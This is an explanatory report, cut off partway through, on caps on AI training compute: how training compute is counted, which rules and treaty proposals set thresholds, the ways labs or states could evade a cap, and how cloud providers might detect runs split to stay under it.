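# Can AI labs evade a cap on training compute, and can large training runs be monitored?

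## What a cap on training compute is and how it could be broken

A compute cap is a rule against training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. Its supporters want to slow AI development. The most capable models have generally taken the most computation to train, and that computation runs on expensive, specialised chips, which governments may be able to find and monitor. As of December 2026 no country appears to have a cap in force. The European Union and California have milder rules, which give developers duties such as safety testing or incident reporting once they pass a set amount of computation. Researchers and two members of the US Congress have proposed actual caps. The practical question is whether a company or a state could exceed such a cap and get away with it.

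### Training, and how to count it

An AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets those numbers. For a language model, the computer runs a stretch of text through the model and compares the model's prediction of each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one. It then works out which way each parameter should move to shrink the error, and moves them all slightly. A training run repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

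Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations the computer needs for this process. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A good estimate needs only two facts about the run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. According to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Since the model has 405 billion parameters, the formula implies about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text. A developer can also use the formula to estimate a run's compute before it starts, which is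 a large part of why regulating compute is appealing. However, regulators and researchers disagree about whether later rounds of training belong in the total.

Running a finished model to produce outputs is called inference, and it takes far less compute than training. Each token takes about two operations per parameter instead of six, because there are no corrections to compute, and one user's question involves thousands of tokens, while training involves trillions. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run. Barnett takes this as the main reason to restrain training rather than use. Once a dangerous model exists, a government that wants to contain it has to watch every small cluster that could run it, and no state can prove to a rival that it has deleted all its copies of a file of about a terabyte.

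Large runs have used thousands of chips at once because one chip is far too slow. A single Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, would need about 80 years to do 10^24 FLOP. It also has only 80 gigabytes of memory, while the parameters of Llama 3.1-405B fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training needs working memory on top of that. Developers therefore spread the model and the data over many chips, which must keep exchanging corrections so that they all train the same model. Rahman gives 400 gigabits per second or more as the standard speed of the links in a modern data centre. Keeping the chips on one site makes those links possible, lets one crew do the repairs, and makes the run more resilient when hardware fails. These are strong reasons of cost and convenience, but they don't make a single site physically necessary, and a developer with something to hide might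 accept a good deal of inconvenience.

### From FLOP to chips

A cap limits total compute, but a verifier (whoever checks that the cap holds) mostly has to look for machines. Converting between compute and a number of chips requires a chip speed and a length of time. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the common 16-bit number format. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses this figure to define its unit of computing capacity, the H100-equivalent. Chips in a real run are slower than their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or roughly 10^21 FLOP in 30 days.

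| Training compute | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | H100s needed to finish in two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 960 | 40 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9,600 | 400 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 96,000 | 4,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 960,000 | 40,000 |

By this measure Llama 3.1-405B was a job for about 37,000 H100s over a month.

The two-year column is the most worrying for a verifier, because a run spread over two years needs only 1/24 as many chips as one finished in a month. Rahman, who models evasion in detail, assumes that an evader would spend at most two years on one run. The table's figures are accurate only to within a factor of two or three. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and an 8-bit number format, which doubles the speed of an H100. Under those assumptions, 390 chips can do 10^24 FLOP in a month, while the table gives 960.

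### Lines that trigger duties and lines that forbid

The compute thresholds that governments have adopted so far are not caps, because a developer may exceed them if it meets certain requirements. US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required companies to tell the government about models above 10^26 operations, report how they protected them from theft, and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reporting above 10^26. A US bill from 2025 would have used the same figure to bring models under federal oversight, also without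 capping training compute. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition but only Congress could adopt it.

Heim and Koessler think compute should serve mainly as a first filter. They consider it the best one available because it correlates with capability, costs little to measure and is known before the model exists. But it is a crude proxy for risk, since some large models are harmless and some small ones are not, so they would use closer tests of the model to decide which safeguards it finally needs. They accept precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided regulators can lift them later. A permanent cap goes further. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit models by what they can do, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's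 capabilities before training it. The two groups disagree more about what to do until better measures exist than about what compute measures.

A company gains much more by evading a ban, such as a cap, than by evading a duty, such as those in the EU AI Act. Hiding a run from the Act saves it some testing and reporting, while hiding a run from a cap gets it a model that its honest competitors cannot have. The record of compliance with today's thresholds, good or bad, will therefore be weak evidence about how well a cap would work.

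Four proposals for international agreements specify a ceiling, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the other three: 10^25 in a 2025 paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in both *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. For comparison, Rahman cites 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. The lowest ceiling would have ruled out all three models, and the highest would allow a run about fifteen times the size of GPT-5's.

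Miotti and Aguirre also limit speed, to 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second respectively, or very roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s running at full speed. Miotti's speed limit would constrain developers well before the ceiling on total compute, since a cluster at that limit would have to run perfectly for more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. At Aguirre's limit, it would take under four months.

| Rule or proposal | Line | Above the line | Status in December 2026 |
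| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reporting, sharing of test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, incident reports | Law |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency, incident reports | Law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 | Pause until a new department sets rules | Bill |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban; monitoring from 10^22 | Proposal |
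| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Ban | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | Ban; licence from 10^25 | Proposal |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Ban; licence from 10^25 | Proposal |

Of the bills covered here, the closest to a cap on training compute is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. Its main provision would permanently ban AI that outperforms people in most domains or could bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, so the pause is in effect a temporary cap at that level. It would last until a new Department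 of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules, after which companies would need a charter. The bill would bind only the United States, though Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, want American foreign policy to seek the same ban abroad.

The rest of the bill forbids any system that shows one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. An inspector can at least count computation against the 10^25 line, but cannot detect such a trait from a chip or an electricity meter. Even so, the political momentum in Washington seems to be behind trait-based bans. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar said in November that a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI would be a priority for the next Congress.

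### The strictest proposal in detail

Rahman calls the draft by Scher and colleagues the most restrictive compute proposal in the literature, and Rahman and Barnett both build on it. All of them work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic if development continues on its present course. That expectation explains the strict limits and the attention to cheating.

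The draft describes a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. Members would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to declare the run in advance and provide the code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the compute. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques from an approved list. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that predate the treaty. By the drafters' count, 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The parameters of many are public, so nobody can recall them, but a treaty can still forbid large modifications.

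A cap on total training compute is hard to enforce if the verifier does not know where the chips are, so the draft also sets a size above which clusters must be registered. Any cluster with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its owner has declared and that inspectors can visit. Chips would count as one cluster if they share a site, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or are networked to work on the same job. States would have 120 days to find and declare all such clusters, and would update the list at least every 90 days. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because such research lowers the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

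A registration threshold of 16 H100s would leave private individuals alone, because that many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist spends. It would also protect the cap, provided that each small cluster works alone. On the drafters' optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the more cautious 40% utilisation in 16-bit format, reaching 10^24 takes about five years. The drafters concede that a threshold this low will be hard to enforce, and they present all their numbers as guesses.

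A cap on training compute has precedents in arms control. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships and required its members to scrap existing ships. As Scher and colleagues say, such precedents show that states can agree to this kind of mechanism. But that doesn't establish that it would work for AI, and computations are much harder to count than battleships.

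### Five ways past a cap

There are four ways a developer could train a model with ten times the permitted compute and face no consequences. The rule might not count some of the work, so that the run is within the limit on paper. The developer might use chips that the verifier isn't watching, either in a secret facility or in many small clusters, each too small to require registration. It might use chips that the verifier is watching but disguise the training as something else, such as inference for paying customers. Or the verifier might recognise the run for what it is, but nobody stops it or punishes the developer in time.

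A developer can evade a cap if the work is not counted, is split up, runs on chips the enforcer doesn't know about, is disguised on chips the enforcer does know about, or is discovered without consequence. Every successful evasion involves at least one of these, and a developer can combine them, for instance by doing half the work in a declared data centre under a false description and half in an undeclared one.

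Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the verifier's job in a similar way. In their scheme, the verifier has to keep monitored chips from breaking the rule, steer all newly made chips into monitored facilities, and find existing chips that are hidden. This covers the middle of the list well. But they take the definition of the limit as given and stop at detection, so they don't address the two ends of the list, which are work that the rule never counts and violations that are discovered but not acted on. Split runs are also hard to fit into their scheme, because the rule allows chips in a cluster below the threshold to go unmonitored, so those chips aren't hidden in the ordinary sense.

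An evader needs only one of the five routes, so blocking one does little good if another stays easy. A perfect register of large data centres won't stop someone who can do the same training in a few dozen small ones. But a verifier doesn't need to make any route impossible. Most evaders want a model that is competitive when it is finished, and a route that triples the cost, takes two years and requires several hundred people to keep quiet may not be worth taking. Each route is therefore best judged by how much it costs, how long it delays the evader and how likely it is to be discovered.

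### Avoidance, violation and who is cheating

A laboratory can get around a cap on training compute without breaking it. If a more efficient training method lets it achieve with 9 × 10^23 FLOP what used to take 5 × 10^24, it has complied with a 10^24 cap. It has also complied if it moves effort into kinds of computation that the rule doesn't cover. Inspectors can't prevent this lawful avoidance, so stopping it requires changing the rule. A violation is a run that the rule forbids. Some violations are open, as when a state announces that it is leaving the agreement and continues training. Detection doesn't help in that case, and the outcome depends on how others respond. The purpose of monitoring is to prevent undetected violations.

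The same conduct can be legal or illegal depending on how the law is drafted. A developer could train one model across sixty sites with 16 H100s each, which would be enough for 10^24 FLOP in a month if splitting the work caused no loss of efficiency. If the law only requires clusters of more than 16 H100s to register and sets no limit on total training compute, none of the sites has to register and the training is legal. Scher and colleagues' draft lets small sets of chips stay outside declared facilities only if the owners do not network them into a larger cluster, rotate them between sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Under that draft, networking the sixty sites would be a violation rather than legal avoidance, though it might still go undetected.

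How hard a cap is to evade also depends heavily on who is evading it. A company that hides a training run from its own government is subject to that government's police powers. The state can require reports of chip holdings and question the technicians who build data centres. It can also inspect the records of chip distributors and electricity suppliers, since the company must buy from them within the country. Any employee who knows about the run can report it.

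A state that cheats on a treaty can use those same powers itself. It can classify the site, order the power company to keep quiet and, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, refuse other countries permission to fly over it. It also has means of restraining whistleblowers that no company has. Foreign verifiers must rely on satellites, spies, trade records and whatever inspections the treaty grants them. Barnett notes that even a government that has declared all its chips must still convince its rivals of this, and that it may be unwilling to open the military data centres they most want to see.

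An intermediate case is a company whose government suspects it of evading the cap but prefers not to investigate. Formally, the company is breaking domestic law, but other treaty members would find it hard to distinguish this from a state programme, and domestic inspectors would not protect them against it. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China each run their own verification, in parallel with the treaty's technical body, so that neither has to rely on what the other reports about its own companies.

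## Which computation counts towards the cap

A cap of 10^24 FLOP is ambiguous until its drafters specify which operations count, whose operations they are, and over what period. The formula of six operations per parameter per token covers only a model's passes over its training text. Developers also use computation to generate artificial training text, let a model practise, run experiments that fail, and build helper models whose only purpose is to train another model. A lab can lawfully use any computation the rule leaves out to make a better model.

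The European Union appears to have the most detailed official counting rules. The AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" training compute, which the Act's preamble extends to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed counting computation towards the threshold if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) have a wider rule, under which developers count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, apart from some listed exceptions. The guidelines aren't binding, and both documents deal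 with a threshold that triggers legal duties, but anyone applying a cap would have to decide the same cases.

| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The main training run and later rounds by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data (text written by an AI model) that stays private | Exempt if other models could reuse the data | Counts, including discarded samples |
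| Generating synthetic data that is public | Exempt if other models could reuse the data | Exempt |
| Training a large "teacher" model that a smaller one learns to imitate | Exempt | Exempt |
| Training several models and merging them | Shared ancestor once, plus each model's own further training | Counts for all the merged models |
| Failed runs and exploratory experiments | Exempt | Exempt |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Every operation counts equally | Every operation counts equally |

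### Training after pre-training

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pre-training is the long run over general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, specially chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Researchers had scaling laws relating performance to pre-training compute, but no comparable laws for the later stages of training. Those stages also used little compute, usually about 1% as much as pre-training and at most about 14%, except in one small robotics model. And because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, regulators who counted fine-tuning would have had to keep remeasuring the model's training compute.

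The argument from size has become weaker. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, used about 20% of its training compute after pre-training, according to Erben and colleagues, who include Heim. They add that they probably wouldn't have foreseen such a shift a year earlier. For Llama 3.1-405B, they estimate that supervised fine-tuning used only about 1%. Most developers don't publish the split, and DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had given details when they wrote.

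Training after pre-training can also matter a great deal even if it uses a small share of the compute. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Their recommendation was reasonable for a reporting threshold in 2024, but under a 10^24 cap on pre-training alone, a lab could stop just short of the limit and then run reinforcement learning for as long as it liked.

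Including reinforcement learning raises a further problem, because much of the work consists of generating attempts, which is inference. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system, is an extreme case. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how a search program used the current network to look many moves ahead, and the network was then trained to predict what the search would choose. The cycle then repeated with the stronger network. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move and the training on that move took 10^11, so a rule covering only parameter updates would miss 99.8% of the work. Erben and colleagues would count the search, because its output depends on the network's current state and would be much less useful for training a different network.

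Language models are a less extreme case. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as learning from it, so if a lab trains on every attempt, generating the attempts takes a quarter of the total computation. That share rises with each attempt the lab discards without training on it.

Some techniques use so little compute that counting them makes no difference. Preference tuning, for example, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For Tülu 405B, an openly documented model from the research institute AllenAI, this took roughly 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the model's total, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. An exemption of that size wouldn't undermine a cap.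 But if a technique that uses very little compute makes a permitted model dangerous, regulators won't be able to detect this by counting operations.

### Data written by other models

Suppose a lab uses a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B to generate 10 trillion tokens of text, keeps the best trillion, and trains a new model with 10 billion parameters on them. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the text takes about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the new model takes 6 × 10^22. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the lab has used about eight times the cap if the generation counts, but is far below it if only the training does.

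Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to generate synthetic training data counts if the data stay private. Discarded samples count too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Public synthetic data are exempt because developers may be unable to tell them from other public text. A developer could therefore avoid counting this compute by publishing the data. That would also give the data to every competitor, which would deter most companies, though perhaps not a lab that releases its models anyway or several labs that want to help each other.

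Erben and colleagues would exempt all reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that the Act's preamble suggests otherwise. They see such data as closer to a human-written dataset than to a part of training, because a lab can store them and use them for many models. Auditors would also struggle to establish how much compute went into the data. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute nobody has disclosed. And a lab that buys its data shouldn't be treated more leniently than one that makes them. These difficulties are real, but the exemption would be far too generous for a cap, since it would let the lab in the example do more than 99% of its work without counting it towards the cap. A cap could require sellers of synthetic data to state the compute behind them, but this would still depend on sellers, including foreign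 ones, being honest.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher" model, raises the same problem. Both EU documents exempt the compute used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing a model in this way can reduce the compute needed by up to about tenfold, and they want regulators to account for the reduction. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then be counted as if it had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

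A cap would limit this gap somewhat, because nobody could lawfully train a new teacher above it, but the strong teachers that already exist would remain. If the rule counted a teacher's whole training compute towards each student's total, every student of Llama 3.1-405B would exceed a 10^24 cap, even a tiny one that runs on a phone. Nobody could apply such a rule to a closed teacher of unknown size. A list of approved techniques, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, could exclude distillation without any counting, at least in runs large enough to need approval.

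### Whose model it is, and when it began

If a cap applied to each calendar year, a lab could train a model up to the limit in December and continue in January. The European Commission avoids this by treating a model as the same model for its whole life. The count begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything that the developer, or anyone working on its behalf, does to the model afterwards, even after release. Pausing a run for a year does not reset the count.

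Counting all of a model's training towards the cap would most affect models that developers keep updating. A model that took 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train and gets 5 × 10^22 FLOP of further training each year would reach a 10^24 cap after four years, even though it might by then be no more capable than newer models trained from scratch. Its developer would have to stop training it or start again with a new model. Regulators would also have to decide when a heavily revised model counts as a new one, and developers would always have an incentive to claim that it does.

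Unrelated companies are harder to deal with. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If it can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission admits that few modifications are currently that large.

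The one-third rule would be much too loose for a cap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25, but under this rule neither company has to notify anyone, although the Commission could still designate the model because of its capabilities. If each further company's one-third limit were based on the compute of the model it received, eight of them in a row could multiply the compute about tenfold. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, because the evidence they reviewed shows a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% from around that point. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered fine-tuning of the largest models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

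A stricter rule would tie the compute total to the model's parameters instead of to a company. Anyone who trained a model further would have to count all the compute already used to train it. Inspectors then wouldn't need to prove that two firms are affiliates or that a contractor was acting on orders. But every openly released model would need a reliable compute figure, and developers would need to keep records of which earlier models each model was built from, which many don't do now. A cap would also have to omit the AI Act's exemption for models used only in research and development before they reach the market, since a lab could keep its most powerful model in-house indefinitely.

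Suppose a developer takes ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, and merges them into a single network that uses only some of its parts for each token. The total is 10^26 if all ten count and 10^25 if only the largest does. Erben and colleagues prefer the lower figure for this kind of merge because they think the merged model probably has few abilities that its parts lack, though they concede that a developer could use merging to hide compute. The Commission counts all ten, which is safer for a cap even if it overstates what merging achieves, because a developer can avoid the higher count by not merging. A related technique is to enlarge a trained model and continue training it, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20% to 76% of the compute. At the upper end, a lab limited to 10^24 FLOP could match a model that would otherwise take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

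### Failed runs and cheap arithmetic

Both EU documents exempt failed runs. The Commission also leaves out computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a better training method. A lab could therefore run any number of experiments below the cap and use what it learned in one very efficient final run. A cap could instead count each experiment towards the model that benefits from it, but one experiment may inform dozens of models, and some inform none. Limiting a lab's total research compute would avoid having to assign experiments to models, but it would also restrict harmless research.

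The Commission's exemption is also worded as if people do the learning, so it is unclear whether it applies when AI agents design the experiments and write the next training program. It would be better to exempt a run only if none of its parameters or outputs go into a later model, because inspectors could at least check that in the files.

Labs mostly can't evade the cap by using low-precision arithmetic. Chips work about twice as fast each time developers halve the number of bits per number. But according to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in 32-bit format performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations in 16-bit, so counting every operation equally is about right. Under that rule, a lab that switches to a format with fewer bits finishes sooner or uses fewer chips, but its allowance stays the same.

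The extreme case is a network whose parameters have only one bit each, so that additions replace most multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the six in the compute formula to as little as 0.16, so the same training run would count for almost forty times less towards a cap. The figure is doubtful because they derive it from energy savings, and an addition is still an operation even if it uses little energy. The wording of the law matters more here, because the EU threshold counts only FLOP, while the revoked US order also covered operations on whole numbers. If a cap left those out, labs would have a reason to train with them.

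### More computation at inference

All these cases concern how a model is made. A lab can also improve a finished model's results by using more computation each time it runs (inference), for instance by letting it write out a long chain of reasoning or by generating many answers and picking the best. Ansari (2026) found nothing about inference in the thresholds of the EU Act or the revoked US order, or in Britain's emerging code of practice (*Beyond Training*).

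Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 10^0.7, or five. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly estimate that a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and programming, increasing inference compute by a factor of 10^5 to 10^6 reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

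The gains are limited, and are largest on problems with checkable answers. Ord noted in early 2025 that many techniques stopped helping beyond a certain point, so a model of GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times the compute. But labs were quickly raising that limit, and OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini.

The other limit is the amount of compute each answer takes. If a model with 100 billion parameters normally writes 1,000 tokens per answer, using 10,000 times the usual compute would take 2 × 10^18 FLOP per answer, or nearly an hour and a half on an H100 at 40% utilisation. Half a million such answers would use as much compute as a 10^24 FLOP training run. A lab under a cap could therefore have outstanding performance on a few thousand important problems long before it could sell that performance to millions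 of customers. This is a serious gap if the cap is meant to prevent a few dangerous discoveries, though a tolerable one if the aim is to slow the spread of powerful AI products.

Labs have plenty of hardware for inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about 4 to 1 between inference and training compute, and predicts that the balance will shift further towards inference. A cap on training alone would not limit most of this compute.

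### Is training compute the right thing to limit?

Inference scaling strengthens an older objection to compute thresholds. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for fixed thresholds to work. Small models often beat larger ones. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports examples from Hooker's later work, including a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that outperforms Falcon, which has 180 billion. Such comparisons are good evidence that better methods and data can make up for size, but they overstate the case against a compute cap because they compare parameters, not training compute. A small model trained on a great deal of text may have taken far more compute than its size suggests.

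Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They see a threshold as a first filter, where a false alarm leads only to a closer look and some paperwork. Erben and colleagues add that the EU can use other grounds to designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. They leave inference out of the count unless it forms part of training, because it mostly happens downstream of the developers the threshold targets.

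This is a good defence of the EU's threshold, but it doesn't apply to a cap. A cap bans any run above it without further assessment, however harmless the model would have been, and allows any run below it unless some other rule applies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) draws the same distinction and concludes that compute thresholds shouldn't determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

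The best remaining argument for a cap on compute is that there is no good alternative. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls compute an indirect but pragmatic proxy, because it is objective and allows early intervention, whereas tests of a model can't cover every risk. Tests of a finished model also come too late to prevent its training, and developers can train a model to do badly on them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) likewise suggests that compute and cost may be the only tenable proxies until governments can evaluate AI systems well. But it makes that case most confidently for light duties such as registration, and calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before stronger restrictions. A cap would forbid many harmless models, so how convincing the argument is depends on how much harm one expects from an unnoticed dangerous model.

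A cap that included inference would be hard to apply. Ord points out that the total would depend on how people use a model, so identical copies could be legal in one office and illegal in another. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that several organisations may run the same agent without knowing of each other, and that training and inference are hard to separate in an agent that keeps learning while it works. Ord tentatively suggests a second, lower threshold of 10^24 FLOP, alongside a general one of 10^26, for models that have had the extra training needed to benefit from long reasoning. For a cap, that would mean a lower limit for reasoning models. This would be much easier to apply than a running total of everyone's use, but inspectors would have to decide which models qualify, and long reasoning is now a standard feature of leading models.

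### Narrow and wide counts

If the cap counts only pre-training, an inspector can check the total with little more than the number of parameters and the number of tokens. But a lab can lawfully get around such a cap by using reinforcement learning, synthetic data, distillation or other people's models. Counting all the computation that improved the model would close most of these loopholes, but the inspector would then have to trace datasets, earlier models and contractors, some of them abroad. Even an honest lab may not know how much computation was used to produce the data it bought.

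But a narrow rule is easier to check only when the inspector works from documents. An inspector who works from the machines gets a total for all the computation the chips did. Erben and colleagues note that this total can't be broken down by technique, so they advise against excluding particular techniques. Yet their own exemptions for failed runs and synthetic data create the same problem. Each exemption gives a lab a way to avoid explaining chip-hours by labeling them exempt.

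Gaps in scope change the total by a factor of ten or more, far more than measurement error does. For 23 models with enough public information, estimates from the hardware and from the formula differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and the Commission accepts an error of 30%. A cap's drafters would gain most by counting all work on a lab's declared chips towards its models, except work the lab can show served another purpose. That would still miss the compute used on someone else's chips to produce the data a lab buys and the models it borrows.

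## Splitting one training run into many smaller ones

In compute structuring, a developer divides one training run into parts that each fall below a reporting or registration threshold. It is the AI equivalent of structuring in finance, where people break a large payment into several small ones, each below the amount that a bank must report to the authorities. If the law counts all the computation that went into a model, the combined run still violates the cap, but inspectors have to find the parts and show that they belong together.

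*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes two ways to split a training run using rented chips. The developer can save the partly trained model and continue training it in another account or with another cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power). Or it can run the parts at the same time at several cloud providers and have the parts exchange updates. Rahman models a developer that instead buys the chips and spreads them over many sites of its own, each small enough to escape registration. A cloud provider can keep records and report suspicious customers, as a bank does, but when the developer owns the sites, there is no outside company on site to do this.

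### What one cloud provider can see

Cloud providers already collect most of the data needed to detect structuring. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), they record which machines each customer rents and for how many hours for billing, and a customer can hardly falsify those figures. They also meter the data that enters and leaves, and they track power use and traffic between machines to keep the equipment healthy. Customers can more easily fake their names, addresses and payment details. Providers normally can't inspect a customer's code or data.

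A cloud provider can use its billing records to work out the most computation a customer could have done, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the hours used and a typical utilisation. If the total is 3 × 10^24 FLOP over a year, the customer may have trained one model that broke a 10^24 FLOP cap, trained ten that didn't, or only used the chips to answer users' questions. But a customer whose total is below the cap can't have broken it with that provider's chips alone, so the provider can leave most of its customers out of further checks.

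Splitting a run over time is the easiest form of structuring to carry out, because it changes almost nothing except the logistics, but it is also the easiest to detect. Training with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. If a lab moved to a new provider every nine days, each of the ten providers would supply only a tenth of the total compute. But each would also see a customer using 32,000 H100s at once, which very few customers do. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate each customer's rate of computation as well as the total. The lab can lower its rate only by using fewer chips for longer.

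If the lab splits the same run across ten providers at the same time, each has a customer using 3,200 H100s for 90 days, which is a lot but not obviously suspicious. A single provider's best remaining clue is the data entering and leaving its network, because a split run has to keep exchanging updates with the other providers, while an ordinary run exchanges little data with outside systems.

### Adding up the records

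Seferis and Fist think providers could catch both kinds of splitting if they pooled their records. In their scheme, each provider first picks out the jobs that could be training. A job qualifies if the customer declares it as training, or if it exceeds a set threshold for total computation, rate of computation or speed of data exchange between machines. For a law that applies from 10^26 operations, they suggest picking out jobs of 10^24 or more, so that providers also notice the pieces of a split run.

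The scheme then adds together the compute used by a customer's jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined rate is high enough to reach it within a few years, inspectors examine the jobs more closely.

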